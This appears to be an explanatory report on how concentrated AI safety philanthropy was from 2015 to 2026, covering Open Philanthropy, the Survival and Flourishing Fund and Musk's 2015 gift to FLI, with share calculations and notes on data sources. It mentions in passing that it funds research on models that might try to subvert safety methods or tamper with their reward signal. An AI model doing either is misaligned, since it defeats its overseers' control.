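# How the largest donors' share of AI safety philanthropy changed, 2015 to 2026

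## How the share of the largest donors is measured

AI safety philanthropy is private giving meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It funds research, policy work and training outside AI companies and governments. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy, for years the field's biggest grantmaker, gave examples of work it had supported. Percy Liang at Stanford University built Cybench, which tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Epoch AI publishes data on the computing power behind leading models. Redwood Research develops safety methods that should work even if a model tries to subvert them. Think tanks such as RAND study how to protect a model's files from theft, and BlueDot Impact has trained more than 4,500 people through online courses.

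People track who supplies this money because so much of it comes from so few sources. Open Philanthropy conceded in the same article that it and its main donor held "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to expand its funding of technical safety research, and was glad that a smaller independent fund had done so earlier. The source of a grant also matters to recipients, especially in politics. A right-of-centre policy group benefits from donors whom its audience can recognise as right-of-centre. Many grantees also want any single source to supply only a minority of their budget, so a dollar from a new donor can allow the largest donor to give about a dollar more. And if one donor supplies most of a field's money, the whole field is affected when that donor changes its mind.

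A donor is the person, household, company or foundation that provides the money, and a grantmaker chooses who receives it. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. For years, treating the two organizations as a single funder made little difference, but that had begun to change by 2024. Open Philanthropy reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes.

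The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) separates the roles of grantmaker and donor more sharply. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications and asks outside assessors to evaluate them, and donors then pay for the grants. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is paying $29.03m of the $63.13m that SFF's main round recommended, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. If grants are counted by donor instead of by grantmaker, 46% of that round moves from SFF to the household that already funds Coefficient Giving.

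### The measures

The largest-donor share is g₁/G, where g₁ is the biggest donor's AI safety giving in a year and G is all recorded AI safety philanthropy that year. The top-two share is (g₁ + g₂)/G, where g₂ is the next biggest donor's AI safety giving that year.

Neither fraction depends on how the remaining money is divided, so the Herfindahl index, which economists use to study concentrated markets, is a useful check. It is the sum of the squares of every donor's share, with each share written as a fraction. The index is 1 for a field with one donor and 0.1 for a field with ten equal donors. If the largest donor gives half the money, the index is 0.5 when a single other donor gives the rest, but only about 0.26 when fifty small donors give 1% each. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

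### The records

Nearly every count uses Open Philanthropy's grants database, which lists each grant's recipient, amount and date and contains no estimates. The database is incomplete. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving promises to publish the "vast majority" of grants, usually within a few months of the award. It withholds a few where publicity could endanger a grantee or harm its work, and sometimes groups similar grants into one entry. It also generally leaves out grants that it recommends to donors other than Good Ventures, to avoid taking credit for their giving. Entries can also change after publication. Manifund saw the 2025 total for one Coefficient fund fall from $97.0m in the two weeks to October 1, 2026, and by mid-October the total was $85.0m. Manifund guesses that staff re-date or reclassify old grants.

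Stephen McAleese used such databases to calculate yearly totals for the field in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2025. Where a fund supports several causes, he estimates the part that goes to AI safety. For the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and young projects, he counted about two thirds of the 2023 total. Some of his choices about what to include largely determine the result for a given year. His chart leaves out a $665m cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, received in 2021. It includes grants that the FTX Future Fund made up to August 2022, though he warns that some may never have reached the recipients.

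The database with the widest coverage is Trace, which the crowdfunding platform Manifund launched in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* reports that it covers $2.8bn of AI safety funding, with more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients, and records going back to 2003. Manifund's software gathers most of this from grantmakers' lists, American tax filings, an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's site and recipients' own disclosures. Where a funder does not report, Manifund enters a guess and marks it as an estimate, because it considers a guess more useful than a blank. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong.

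Guesses can make up nearly all of a funder's record in Trace. Trace lists $47m of giving by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, but Manifund can itemise only 9% of it. Trace also uses data from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and from both SFF's grant list and Tallinn's own list of donations. Calculating a donor's share from Trace therefore requires removing the government money and checking that Tallinn's gifts are not counted twice.

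### The year 2024 as an example

The dollar amounts below come from a table of 2024 figures that McAleese posted in a comment under the overview, and the percentages are calculated from them. The last column excludes three rows that are not philanthropy: the US National Science Foundation (a government agency), OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, and the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI).

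| Funder | 2024 ($m) | Share of all rows | Share without government and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | 57.2% | 72.0% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| US National Science Foundation | 10.0 | 9.0% | – |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | 8.9% | – |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 | 3.6% | 4.5% |
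| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 | 2.7% | – |
| Manifund | 1.5 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Other | 1.0 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Total | 111.2 | 100% | 100% of 88.3 |

Open Philanthropy accounts for 57% of all funding in the table ($63.6m of $111.2m) and 72% of the philanthropic funding ($63.6m of $88.3m). The top two donors, Open Philanthropy and SFF, together account for 69% of all funding and 87% of the philanthropic funding. The Herfindahl index for the philanthropic rows is about 0.55, which is equivalent to a field with fewer than two equal donors. Open Philanthropy's squared share contributes 0.52 of that. For all nine rows, the index is about 0.36.

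These rows list grantmakers rather than donors. The top two are fairly good proxies for donors, because nearly all the money in Open Philanthropy's database came from Good Ventures and Tallinn was the only funder in SFF's 2024 round. The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund pool gifts from many people, so treating each as one donor overstates the index, but by less than 0.003.

The SFF figure is the most doubtful one in the table. McAleese noted that SFF's grants for all causes came to $19.86m, of which he counted $13.2m as AI safety. The larger figure matches the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) to the dollar, but that announcement covers only one round of applications. SFF's homepage gives a total of $41m for everything it organised in 2024. Replacing $13.2m with $41m in the table raises the philanthropic total to $116.1m and lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 55%.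 The top-two share rises to 90%, and the index falls to 0.43.

Counting the whole $41m would overstate SFF's AI giving, since SFF also supports biosecurity and other causes. A tally of the following year's round, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), put AI at about $29m of $34.33m. If the same proportion held in 2024, SFF gave around $35m to AI, and Open Philanthropy's share was about 58%. In *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (2025), Tallinn reported a higher figure of $51m in grants to final recipients across all causes, plus $2.0m for administration and software. Even if all $51m had gone to AI safety, Open Philanthropy would still have provided half of the field's philanthropic funding.

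### Four choices that move the number

McAleese counts only research on risks from advanced AI, including existential risks, as AI safety, and leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. One reader objected that AI safety is a branch of research and development, and that activism and policy work belong under a broader name. There is also disagreement about whose spending to include. McAleese estimated that four companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, together spend about $32m a year on their own safety teams, with a range of $19m to $54m. He multiplied team size by salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. Adding that $32m to his full table lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 44% ($63.6m of $143.2m).

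The label on a grant can matter as much as the definition. The twenty entries at the top of Good Ventures' *Grants Database* all date from June 2025. Thirteen of them, worth $29.2m, carry the label for AI risk. Another three, worth $26.8m, went to AI safety training and careers, including $25.6m for BlueDot Impact, but Good Ventures files them under "Global Catastrophic Risks". A compiler who filters by the AI label would miss nearly half of the AI safety money in these twenty entries.

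A grant can be counted when it is awarded, as a commitment, or when it is paid out, as a disbursement, often over several later years. Most databases record commitments. BlueDot's three-year grant of $25.6m, for example, is recorded in full in June 2025, though spread evenly it would be about $8.5m a year. McAleese attributes the large swings in Open Philanthropy's annual totals to such grants, and gives the example of $11m over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, all recorded in 2021. Counting commitments overstates a large donor's share in the year of the award and understates it in later years, when the grantee is still spending the money.

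Small donors' figures can also include money that has not yet been paid, though for a shorter time. When SFF announced its 2024 round, it had recommended $19.01m, of which Tallinn had already paid $3.99m through a faster channel called Speculation Grants. The other $15.02m had not been paid, and SFF warned that some grants might fall through.

Some funders give to other funders, who grant the money again. McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy has supplied roughly half of the Long-Term Future Fund's income, and he subtracts those gifts from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting them twice. This gives the right total for the field but credits the money to the intermediary. Crediting half of the fund's $4m to Good Ventures, where it originated, raises the largest-donor share from 72% to 74%. The National Science Foundation row also includes some money from Open Philanthropy, which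 supplied $5m of that programme's $20m.

Counting regranted money twice lowers the original donor's measured share. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $12m to the research nonprofit FAR AI to distribute to technical safety projects, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. Adding FAR AI's onward grants as a new row would raise the philanthropic total from $88.3m to $100.3m and reduce Open Philanthropy's share to 63%. Compilers correct for this overlap in different ways. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which covers giving in the wider effective altruism movement, deducts overlapping grants from Open Philanthropy's side. An earlier version by someone else deducted them from the receiving fund.

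**Unpublished grants.** McAleese collected his 2024 figures in January 2025, when a publication lag of a few months would still have hidden many of the year's later grants. His $63.6m total for Open Philanthropy looks too low. Open Philanthropy says it committed roughly $50m to technical AI safety research in 2024, which would leave under $14m for policy work, training and everything else. That seems small given that a single policy grant, to the Center for a New American Security in June 2025, was $8.3m.

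It is hard to say how much spending is missing. *Historical EA funding data* later revised Open Philanthropy's 2024 and 2025 figures to allow for grants that were late or would never appear. A commenter there thought the database might lack as much as half of the organisation's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. If half were also missing for 2024, which is probably too pessimistic for an older year, Open Philanthropy's row would double to $127.2m, the philanthropic total would reach $151.9m, and the share would be 84%.

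Leaving out other donors' grants makes the largest donors' share look too high. McAleese's table has no row for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on their giving. Longview directed more than $60m in 2025, over twice its 2024 amount, according to Manifund's figures. The table may therefore be missing something like $30m for 2024, though not all of Longview's money goes to AI.

### The climate comparison

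One published figure does not fit any of these counts. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy wrote that philanthropists gave about $9–15bn to fight climate change in 2023, the latest year with data, which was roughly 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750m for AI safety and security in 2024, four to seven times McAleese's total. His $63.6m for Open Philanthropy would be 8–14% of that, which is hard to reconcile with the "concentrated share" that Open Philanthropy claimed for itself and Good Ventures one paragraph before the climate comparison.

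Rounding cannot explain the gap. For McAleese's $111.2m to be right, climate giving would have to be between 81 and 135 times as large as AI safety giving. The corrections above do not close the gap either, even at their most generous. The doubled figure of $127m for Open Philanthropy, the full $41m for SFF, $30m for Longview and the $11.5m in the other philanthropic rows add up to about $210m, less than half of the lowest figure that the climate comparison implies.

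Open Philanthropy gave the ratio without a breakdown, but the rest most likely comes from a wider definition. "AI safety and security" could include work on privacy, fairness or cybersecurity that McAleese excludes, and large foundations that no compiler of AI safety funding data tracks may pay for much of that work. Multi-year commitments counted at full value would add more, as would private gifts known only to Open Philanthropy's advisers. The author may also have had the current rate of giving in mind. Coefficient's database now shows $409m for 2025 across its two most relevant funds, which alone is close to the bottom of the range.

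A wider definition of the field would change Open Philanthropy's total as well as the field's, so dividing McAleese's $63.6m by $450m combines figures based on different definitions. The climate comparison is good evidence that the field is larger than the totals in the compilers' tables, but it can't be used as a denominator without the list of grants behind the ratio.

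## Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute, 2015

In 2014, two organisations did nearly all the work that people then called AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied the mathematics of making very capable AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University studied large-scale risks more broadly. Its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence* that year, which brought AI safety to a much wider audience.

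MIRI depended on gifts from individuals. It raised $1,237,557 in 2014, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). About $250,000 of that came from the foundation of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, gave about $105,000, and Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall together put up $200,000 to match other people's donations. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) shows that McCaleb had given $525,000 in the twelve months to February 2014, a third of everything MIRI raised apart from gifts in kind. The pool of likely donors was narrow. When MIRI asked its larger donors how they had first heard of it, 21 of the 35 or so who answered named the blog posts of its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

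FHI relied on institutions instead. Its manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told a colleague that industry and academic funders supplied more than 80% of its budget of about £700,000 a year (Nick Beckstead, 2014, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*). Most of the rest was a gift from Alexander Tamas that paid for one researcher's fellowship. Philanthropy therefore supplied less than £140,000 a year, or about $200,000 at the exchange rate implied by *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey of the field.

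Adding that $200,000 to MIRI's donations gives about $1.44m of philanthropy in 2014. Thiel's foundation was probably the largest donor, with 17% ($0.25m of $1.44m). The top two donors together gave between 25% and 31%, depending on how much of the $200,000 in matching money came from Tallinn. These figures leave out small gifts to Cambridge University's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), including £60,000 from Tallinn. Even so, the field was tiny, and its funding was far less concentrated than in 2024, when Open Philanthropy supplied at least half of the money.

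### What the field spent

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is the best source on the field's size in these years. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. If only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the fraction from its list of projects. He included safety teams at companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but these figures are rough because he asked around about how much time individual researchers spent on safety and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. He left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science that might prove relevant.

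| Year | All spending ($m) | Company teams ($m) | Without companies ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 2015 | 3.28 | 0.70 | 2.58 |
| 2016 | 6.56 | 1.60 | 4.96 |
| 2017 (forecast) | 10.5 | 2.10 | 8.4 |

Farquhar called the 2017 forecast a very loose guess. He also tried to count money in the year the work took place, regardless of when it was granted. For example, MIRI raised $1.24m in 2014 but accounts for only $0.95m of that year's total.

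### The gift and the first grant round

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014 and run by volunteers, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It also published an open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, that called for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". On January 15 Musk announced he would give FLI $10m for such research. He cited the researchers' agreement as his reason in a statement reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). CSER (2015) reported that most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as law, ethics and economics.

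FLI set aside $6m for a first round and invited proposals for individual projects and for policy research centres. About 300 researchers asked for $105m in total, according to the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). After two stages of review, FLI awarded 37 projects $7.1m, about 7% of the sum requested. The largest award, $1.5m, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre, and the other 36 averaged about $155,000 each. The winners included a Carnegie Mellon project on AI systems that explain their decisions and a study of human control over autonomous weapons. FLI planned to fund the teams for up to three years, and most projects were due to start by September 2015, according to Revathi Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015).

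The round exceeded $6m because Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Its staff had read the first applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and decided that $6m would leave promising proposals unfunded. The terms of Musk's gift were a second reason. FLI had to spend his $6m at $2m a year for three years, but many applicants wanted money for only one or two years. If FLI had committed the first year's $2m and a quarter of it went to one-year projects, the remaining projects would have needed only $1.5m in the second year, leaving $0.5m of Musk's money unused. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, so it could cover the shorter projects. Some applicants also agreed to spread their budgets over more years.

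Musk thus paid for about $5.9m of the round, or 83%, and Open Philanthropy paid for the other 17%. Open Philanthropy had influence beyond its share of the funding, because its representatives sat in on the panel meeting that decided the awards.

MIRI administered three of the grants, worth $336,060 over three years, or under 5% of the round. The Oxford and Cambridge centre received 21%, and nearly all the rest went to people outside the established organisations, mostly in universities. Farquhar counted more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes in 2016, and he credited FLI's grants with the growth in smaller technical projects. But reviewers favoured proposals under $100,000, and Open Philanthropy thought this might have helped drive away some strong teams from leading institutions. It suspected this was partly why deep learning, the approach behind most recent progress in AI,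 was under-represented among the winners.

### How a donor can exceed 100% of a field

Musk's $10m commitment was 305% of the $3.28m that the field spent in 2015. The share exceeds 100% because the spending total includes none of his gift. Farquhar assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing that year, because university bureaucracies take months to pass money on.

One solution is to compare gifts only with other gifts, as the next table does for 2015. It excludes the $166,943 that MIRI received from FLI, which would otherwise count twice, and uses the 2014 figure for private giving to FHI, on the assumption that it did not change.

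| Gifts in 2015 | $m | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Musk to FLI | 10.0 | 78% |
| Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy, to FLI | 1.2 | 9% |
| Other donors to MIRI | 1.4 | 11% |
| Private donors to FHI | 0.2 | 2% |
| Total | 12.8 | 100% |

Musk gave 78% of the listed money, and the top two donors together gave 87%. The Herfindahl index is about 0.62, equivalent to 1.6 equal donors. The list surely misses some small gifts, but they would have to total $7.2m for Musk's share to fall to half. On a stricter count, which includes only the part of his gift that FLI awarded that year, Musk's share is 68% ($5.9m of $8.7m). FLI was holding the other $4m for a later round.

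The alternative is to compare the grantees' spending with the field's spending. Farquhar assumed that grantees would spend 37% of their awards in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. On that schedule, they spent $2.19m of Musk's $5.9m in 2016, a third of the field's $6.56m. The last two rows of the next table instead spread the grants evenly over 36 months from September 2015 and adjust the field's totals to match.

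| Musk's share of spending | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's schedule, all spending | 0% | 33% | 17% |
| Farquhar's schedule, without company teams | 0% | 44% | 22% |
| Even payments, all spending | 16% | 31% | 18% |
| Even payments, without company teams | 20% | 42% | 23% |

The two schedules differ mainly for 2015. Some evidence suggests that money moved sooner than Farquhar assumed. *2015 in review* (MIRI, 2016) records that MIRI received $166,943 in 2015, half of what FLI had promised MIRI over three years. But MIRI was a small nonprofit that could take payment quickly, and it may not have spent the money that year.

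The rows that exclude company teams still understate Musk's share of philanthropy, because they include FHI's academic and industry funding. If academic and industry funders still covered 80% of FHI's ordinary budget in 2016, excluding their money would raise Musk's share for that year to about 50%.

The size and date of Musk's lead depend on whether donations are counted when they are given or when they are spent. He dominated giving in 2015 and gave nothing new to FLI's programme in 2016. But his influence measured by spending peaked in 2016, a year after the announcement. A researcher hired with his money in 2017 would not appear in that year's gifts.

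### Why the lead did not last

Musk's share of spending roughly halved between 2016 and 2017, mainly because the field grew. In Farquhar's schedule, spending from the gift fell by a sixth, while the field's total was forecast to rise by 60%. Company teams and new university centres accounted for part of that rise, and Open Philanthropy was starting to make much larger grants.

In *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, Evan Gaensbauer (2016) quoted Topher Hallquist, a small donor who had become cautious about giving to the field because Musk's $10m made good uses for extra money harder to find. Gaensbauer thought the field could absorb $10–25m in 2016, and that FLI could easily have awarded more than twice as much as it did. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy would have given more if it had seen more grants worth making. Open Philanthropy's account supports the commenter.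 It chose to give $1,186,000 because that would cover all the proposals the panel judged strongest. There is also little sign that Musk's gift drove donors away from MIRI, where contributions rose 28% in 2015 even though Thiel stopped giving.

Gaensbauer also expected FLI to grant another $5m within a year, but it did not. In February 2017 Farquhar warned that the grants supporting FLI's researchers, along with FHI's, would end in 2018, "potentially creating a funding cliff". He knew FLI had announced a second round, and he advised donors not to pass up urgent opportunities just to save money for the gap, since other funders might appear.

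Future of Life Institute's *FLI July 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced a second round of grants, with $2m from Musk for 10 projects on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Demand was still high, with 181 teams applying for a total of $47m, according to Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). The new projects could run for up to three years from September 2018, when the longest of the first grants were ending, but the new money was too little to replace those grants. Spread over three years, $2m is about $0.7m a year, or 6% of the field's forecast spending for 2017, compared with $2.4m a year from the first round.

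Future of Life Institute (2018) described both rounds as part of Musk's original $10m pledge. Together they used about $8m of it, leaving about $2m that neither round accounts for.

There is little record of Musk's later giving to AI safety. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* lists the Musk Foundation among FLI's funders but gives no amount, so it may refer only to the 2015 gift. FLI's *Finances* calls Musk's money "seed funding" and describes another donor, who gave in 2021, as FLI's largest by far. FLI now refuses donations from AI companies, including Musk's own.

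Musk also backed OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founders announced $1bn in pledges, but these were for AI research in general, and counting them all as safety philanthropy would make every other gift of the period look negligible. Counting only OpenAI's safety work makes little difference to Musk's share. Farquhar estimated that the safety team cost about $0.45m in 2016, and crediting all of that to Musk would raise his share of the year's spending from 33% to 40%.

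## Open Philanthropy's rise to dominance, 2016 to 2021

Good Ventures gave about 9% of recorded AI safety funding in 2015, all of it through one Open Philanthropy grant to the programme that Musk had started. By 2017, Good Ventures was giving most of that funding.

Open Philanthropy began as a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, and became a separate organisation in 2017. Its staff advised Good Ventures on causes beyond GiveWell's speciality of charities working in poor countries. They were slow to take up AI. GiveWell's informal review of MIRI in 2012 was negative, and Karnofsky long doubted that anyone could usefully prepare for a technology that might be a century away.

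Karnofsky had changed his mind by 2016, when Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a major priority. He now saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He had also talked to researchers about technical problems they could already work on, such as how to stop an AI system from tampering with its reward signal. The field also had few rich backers. The only private funder of similar size that Open Philanthropy knew of was Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI.

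Open Philanthropy expected to spend more staff time than money at first. It saw few grants ready to make, and warned that it might not recommend large amounts for a long time. Less than a year later, it recommended $30m for a single organisation.

### The main grants

Open Philanthropy's first large AI safety award, $5.6m over five years, helped Stuart Russell launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016. Open Philanthropy renewed it in 2021 with $11m over another five years. McAleese used this renewal as his example of a multi-year grant.

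MIRI waited longer for a large grant. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and feared that a bigger grant would look like an endorsement. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75m over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* credits the change largely to one outside reviewer, a well-regarded machine learning researcher who thought highly of MIRI's work on "logical induction". This is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical, but it had by then made several other AI grants, so it worried less about what a large one would signal. In 2019 it gave MIRI another $2.65m over two years, and in 2020 another $7.7m.

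The $30m went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in March 2017. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support of $10m a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived soon, a leading developer would have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

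It is debatable whether this grant was AI safety philanthropy. Most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable, and Farquhar had put the cost of its safety team at only $0.45m in 2016. Karnofsky reported about $40m of AI grants for 2017 in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, so leaving OpenAI out cuts that year's total to about $10m. OpenAI also may not have needed the money. In a later discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one participant who had discussed the question with Karnofsky thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have held its 2019 fundraising sooner. Another asked whether OpenAI would have achieved enough by that earlier date to attract Microsoft's $1bn.

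The largest grant of the period, made in January 2019, gave Georgetown University $55m over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET is a Washington think tank that advises policymakers on technology and national security. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that officials focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents and arms races. Open Philanthropy also worried that the centre might draw attention to AI and bring on regulation too early. It gave CSET another $8m in January 2021 and $38.9m over three years that August.

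### How a $55m grant fits into a $40m field

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, roughly estimated in *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) that donors in the effective altruism movement spent about $40m on AI risk in 2019. That figure seems too low, since the Georgetown grant alone was $55m.

For its 2019 figure, 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017–2019, because they are large, irregular and often last three years or more. It made some minor adjustments, then added a guess of $30m a year for other donors' giving to all long-term and movement-building causes together, which it divided between causes based on its impressions.

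The average is easy to check. Open Philanthropy made about $40m of AI grants in 2017 and gave Georgetown $55m in 2019. Three smaller awards add $5.0m:

- $1.25m for PhD fellowships in 2018, which Open Philanthropy spread over five years
- the $2.65m for MIRI in 2019
- $1.11m over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's research at Berkeley, listed in Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*

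Together these make $100m, or $33.3m a year, which leaves at most $6.7m of the $40m for everyone else.

80,000 Hours' figure of $40m a year for AI almost certainly includes a third of the Georgetown grant. If 80,000 Hours had excluded the grant as policy work, Open Philanthropy's average would have been about $15m a year. Other donors would then have had to give AI $25m of the $30m a year that 80,000 Hours guessed they gave to all long-term and movement-building causes.

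The next table shows Open Philanthropy's share of 2019 giving under each treatment. Every row assumes that other donors gave $6.7m. "Spread over its term" means counting a grant in equal yearly instalments from the year of the award, so the 2019 figure includes part of earlier grants that were still running, such as the one to OpenAI.

| Treatment | Open Philanthropy ($m) | All donors ($m) | Share |
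|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2019 award counted in full | 58.8 | 65.5 | 90% |
| Awards averaged over 2017–2019 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 83% |
| Each award spread over its term | 25.3 | 32.0 | 79% |
| Georgetown excluded, the rest averaged | 15.0 | 21.7 | 69% |
| Georgetown excluded, the rest counted in full | 3.8 | 10.5 | 36% |

The share in the bottom row is too low because it omits Open Philanthropy's 2019 grants to its second class of AI fellows and to Ought, a research nonprofit. Allowing $5m for these and any other small grants would raise the share to 57%.

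Spreading is the best of these treatments for judging how much the field depended on one donor, because it matches money to the years in which grantees could use it and gives a total of $32m, reasonably close to the $40m. Averaging over 2017–2019 gives exactly $40m, but only because the $6.7m is the difference between the average and $40m. Averaging also assigns two thirds of Georgetown's money to years before the centre opened.

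Excluding policy work makes sense when measuring technical research alone, but the same rule then has to apply to other grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* estimates that governance work accounted for more than 90% of the Georgetown grant and between 35% and 90% of the OpenAI grant. Excluding the governance share of the OpenAI grant would remove another $10.5m to $27m from the three-year total. Open Philanthropy filed both grants under AI risk.

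The year of the Georgetown grant is uncertain. The database dates it to January 2019, but Karnofsky (2019), in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, called it the largest AI recommendation of 2018. If awards are counted in full in the year they are made, using Karnofsky's date would move $55m from 2019 to 2018 and lower Open Philanthropy's share for 2019 from 90% to 36%.

### Year by year

Karnofsky's reviews for 2018 to 2020 give no total for AI. Filtering the grants database by label would again miss some awards. For example, *Historical EA funding data* reports that an AI grant of over $13m was labelled only "Longtermism" in a download.

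The table below therefore uses Karnofsky's $40m for 2017 and adds up the individual awards described above for the other years, so those totals are minimums. The shares for 2016 to 2020 again assume $6.7m from other donors, which is probably too high for 2016, when the field was smaller.

| Year | Awards in full ($m) | Share | Awards spread over their terms ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6.1 | 47% | 1.6 | 19% |
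| 2017 | 40.0 | 86% | 18.6 | 74% |
| 2018 | 1.2 | 16% | 12.6 | 65% |
| 2019 | 58.8 | 90% | 25.3 | 79% |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 53% | 21.8 | 76% |
| 2021 | 57.9 | 67% | 34.8 | 55% |

For 2021 the table adds $22m for Jaan Tallinn, the amount he gave to all causes according to *jaan tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview*. The table leaves out that year's cryptocurrency gifts, which were large enough to change the donors' shares completely.

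Open Philanthropy's share stayed between 65% and 79% from 2017 to 2020 when awards are spread over the years they funded. If each award is instead counted in full in the year it was made, Open Philanthropy appears to have nearly left the field in 2018, returned in 2019 and pulled back again in 2020. In fact, it was still funding OpenAI in 2018 and Georgetown in 2020 through grants awarded the year before.

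The 2018 row is the least complete. Open Philanthropy's other grants that year included awards to FHI and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. But the missing awards from 2018 and 2019 can hardly have exceeded $20m in total, because a larger sum would put Open Philanthropy's three-year average above the whole $40m.

Some grant dates are also unclear at the end of 2020. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* lists continued support for CHAI and CSET among the 2020 grants. These are probably the $11m and $8m grants that other records date to 2021. Moving both to 2020 raises that year's share, counted in full, from 53% to 80% and lowers the 2021 share from 67% to 58%.

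Spreading grants over their official terms can also mislead, because grantees do not always spend the money on that schedule. This method gives Georgetown's CSET $32m for 2021, because its first award was still running when two new ones arrived. But CSET describes its Open Philanthropy money as more than $100m for 2019 to 2025. The three awards total $101.9m, or about $14.6m a year over those seven years. On that schedule, Open Philanthropy's 2021 share falls from 55% to 38%, though counting its smaller grants from that year would raise it.

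The swings in giving had little to do with how rich the donors were. Sempere, in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, plotted Open Philanthropy's giving against Moskovitz's fortune and found no clear match. Open Philanthropy said its spending on governance grants depended on how much time staff had and which opportunities they found in a given year. It was not short of money, but in 2018 it decided to hold more in reserve while it worked out its priorities. By 2021 it was giving more to every cause. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, reported over $400m of grants in total, up from over $200m the year before.

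### Was it a near-monopoly?

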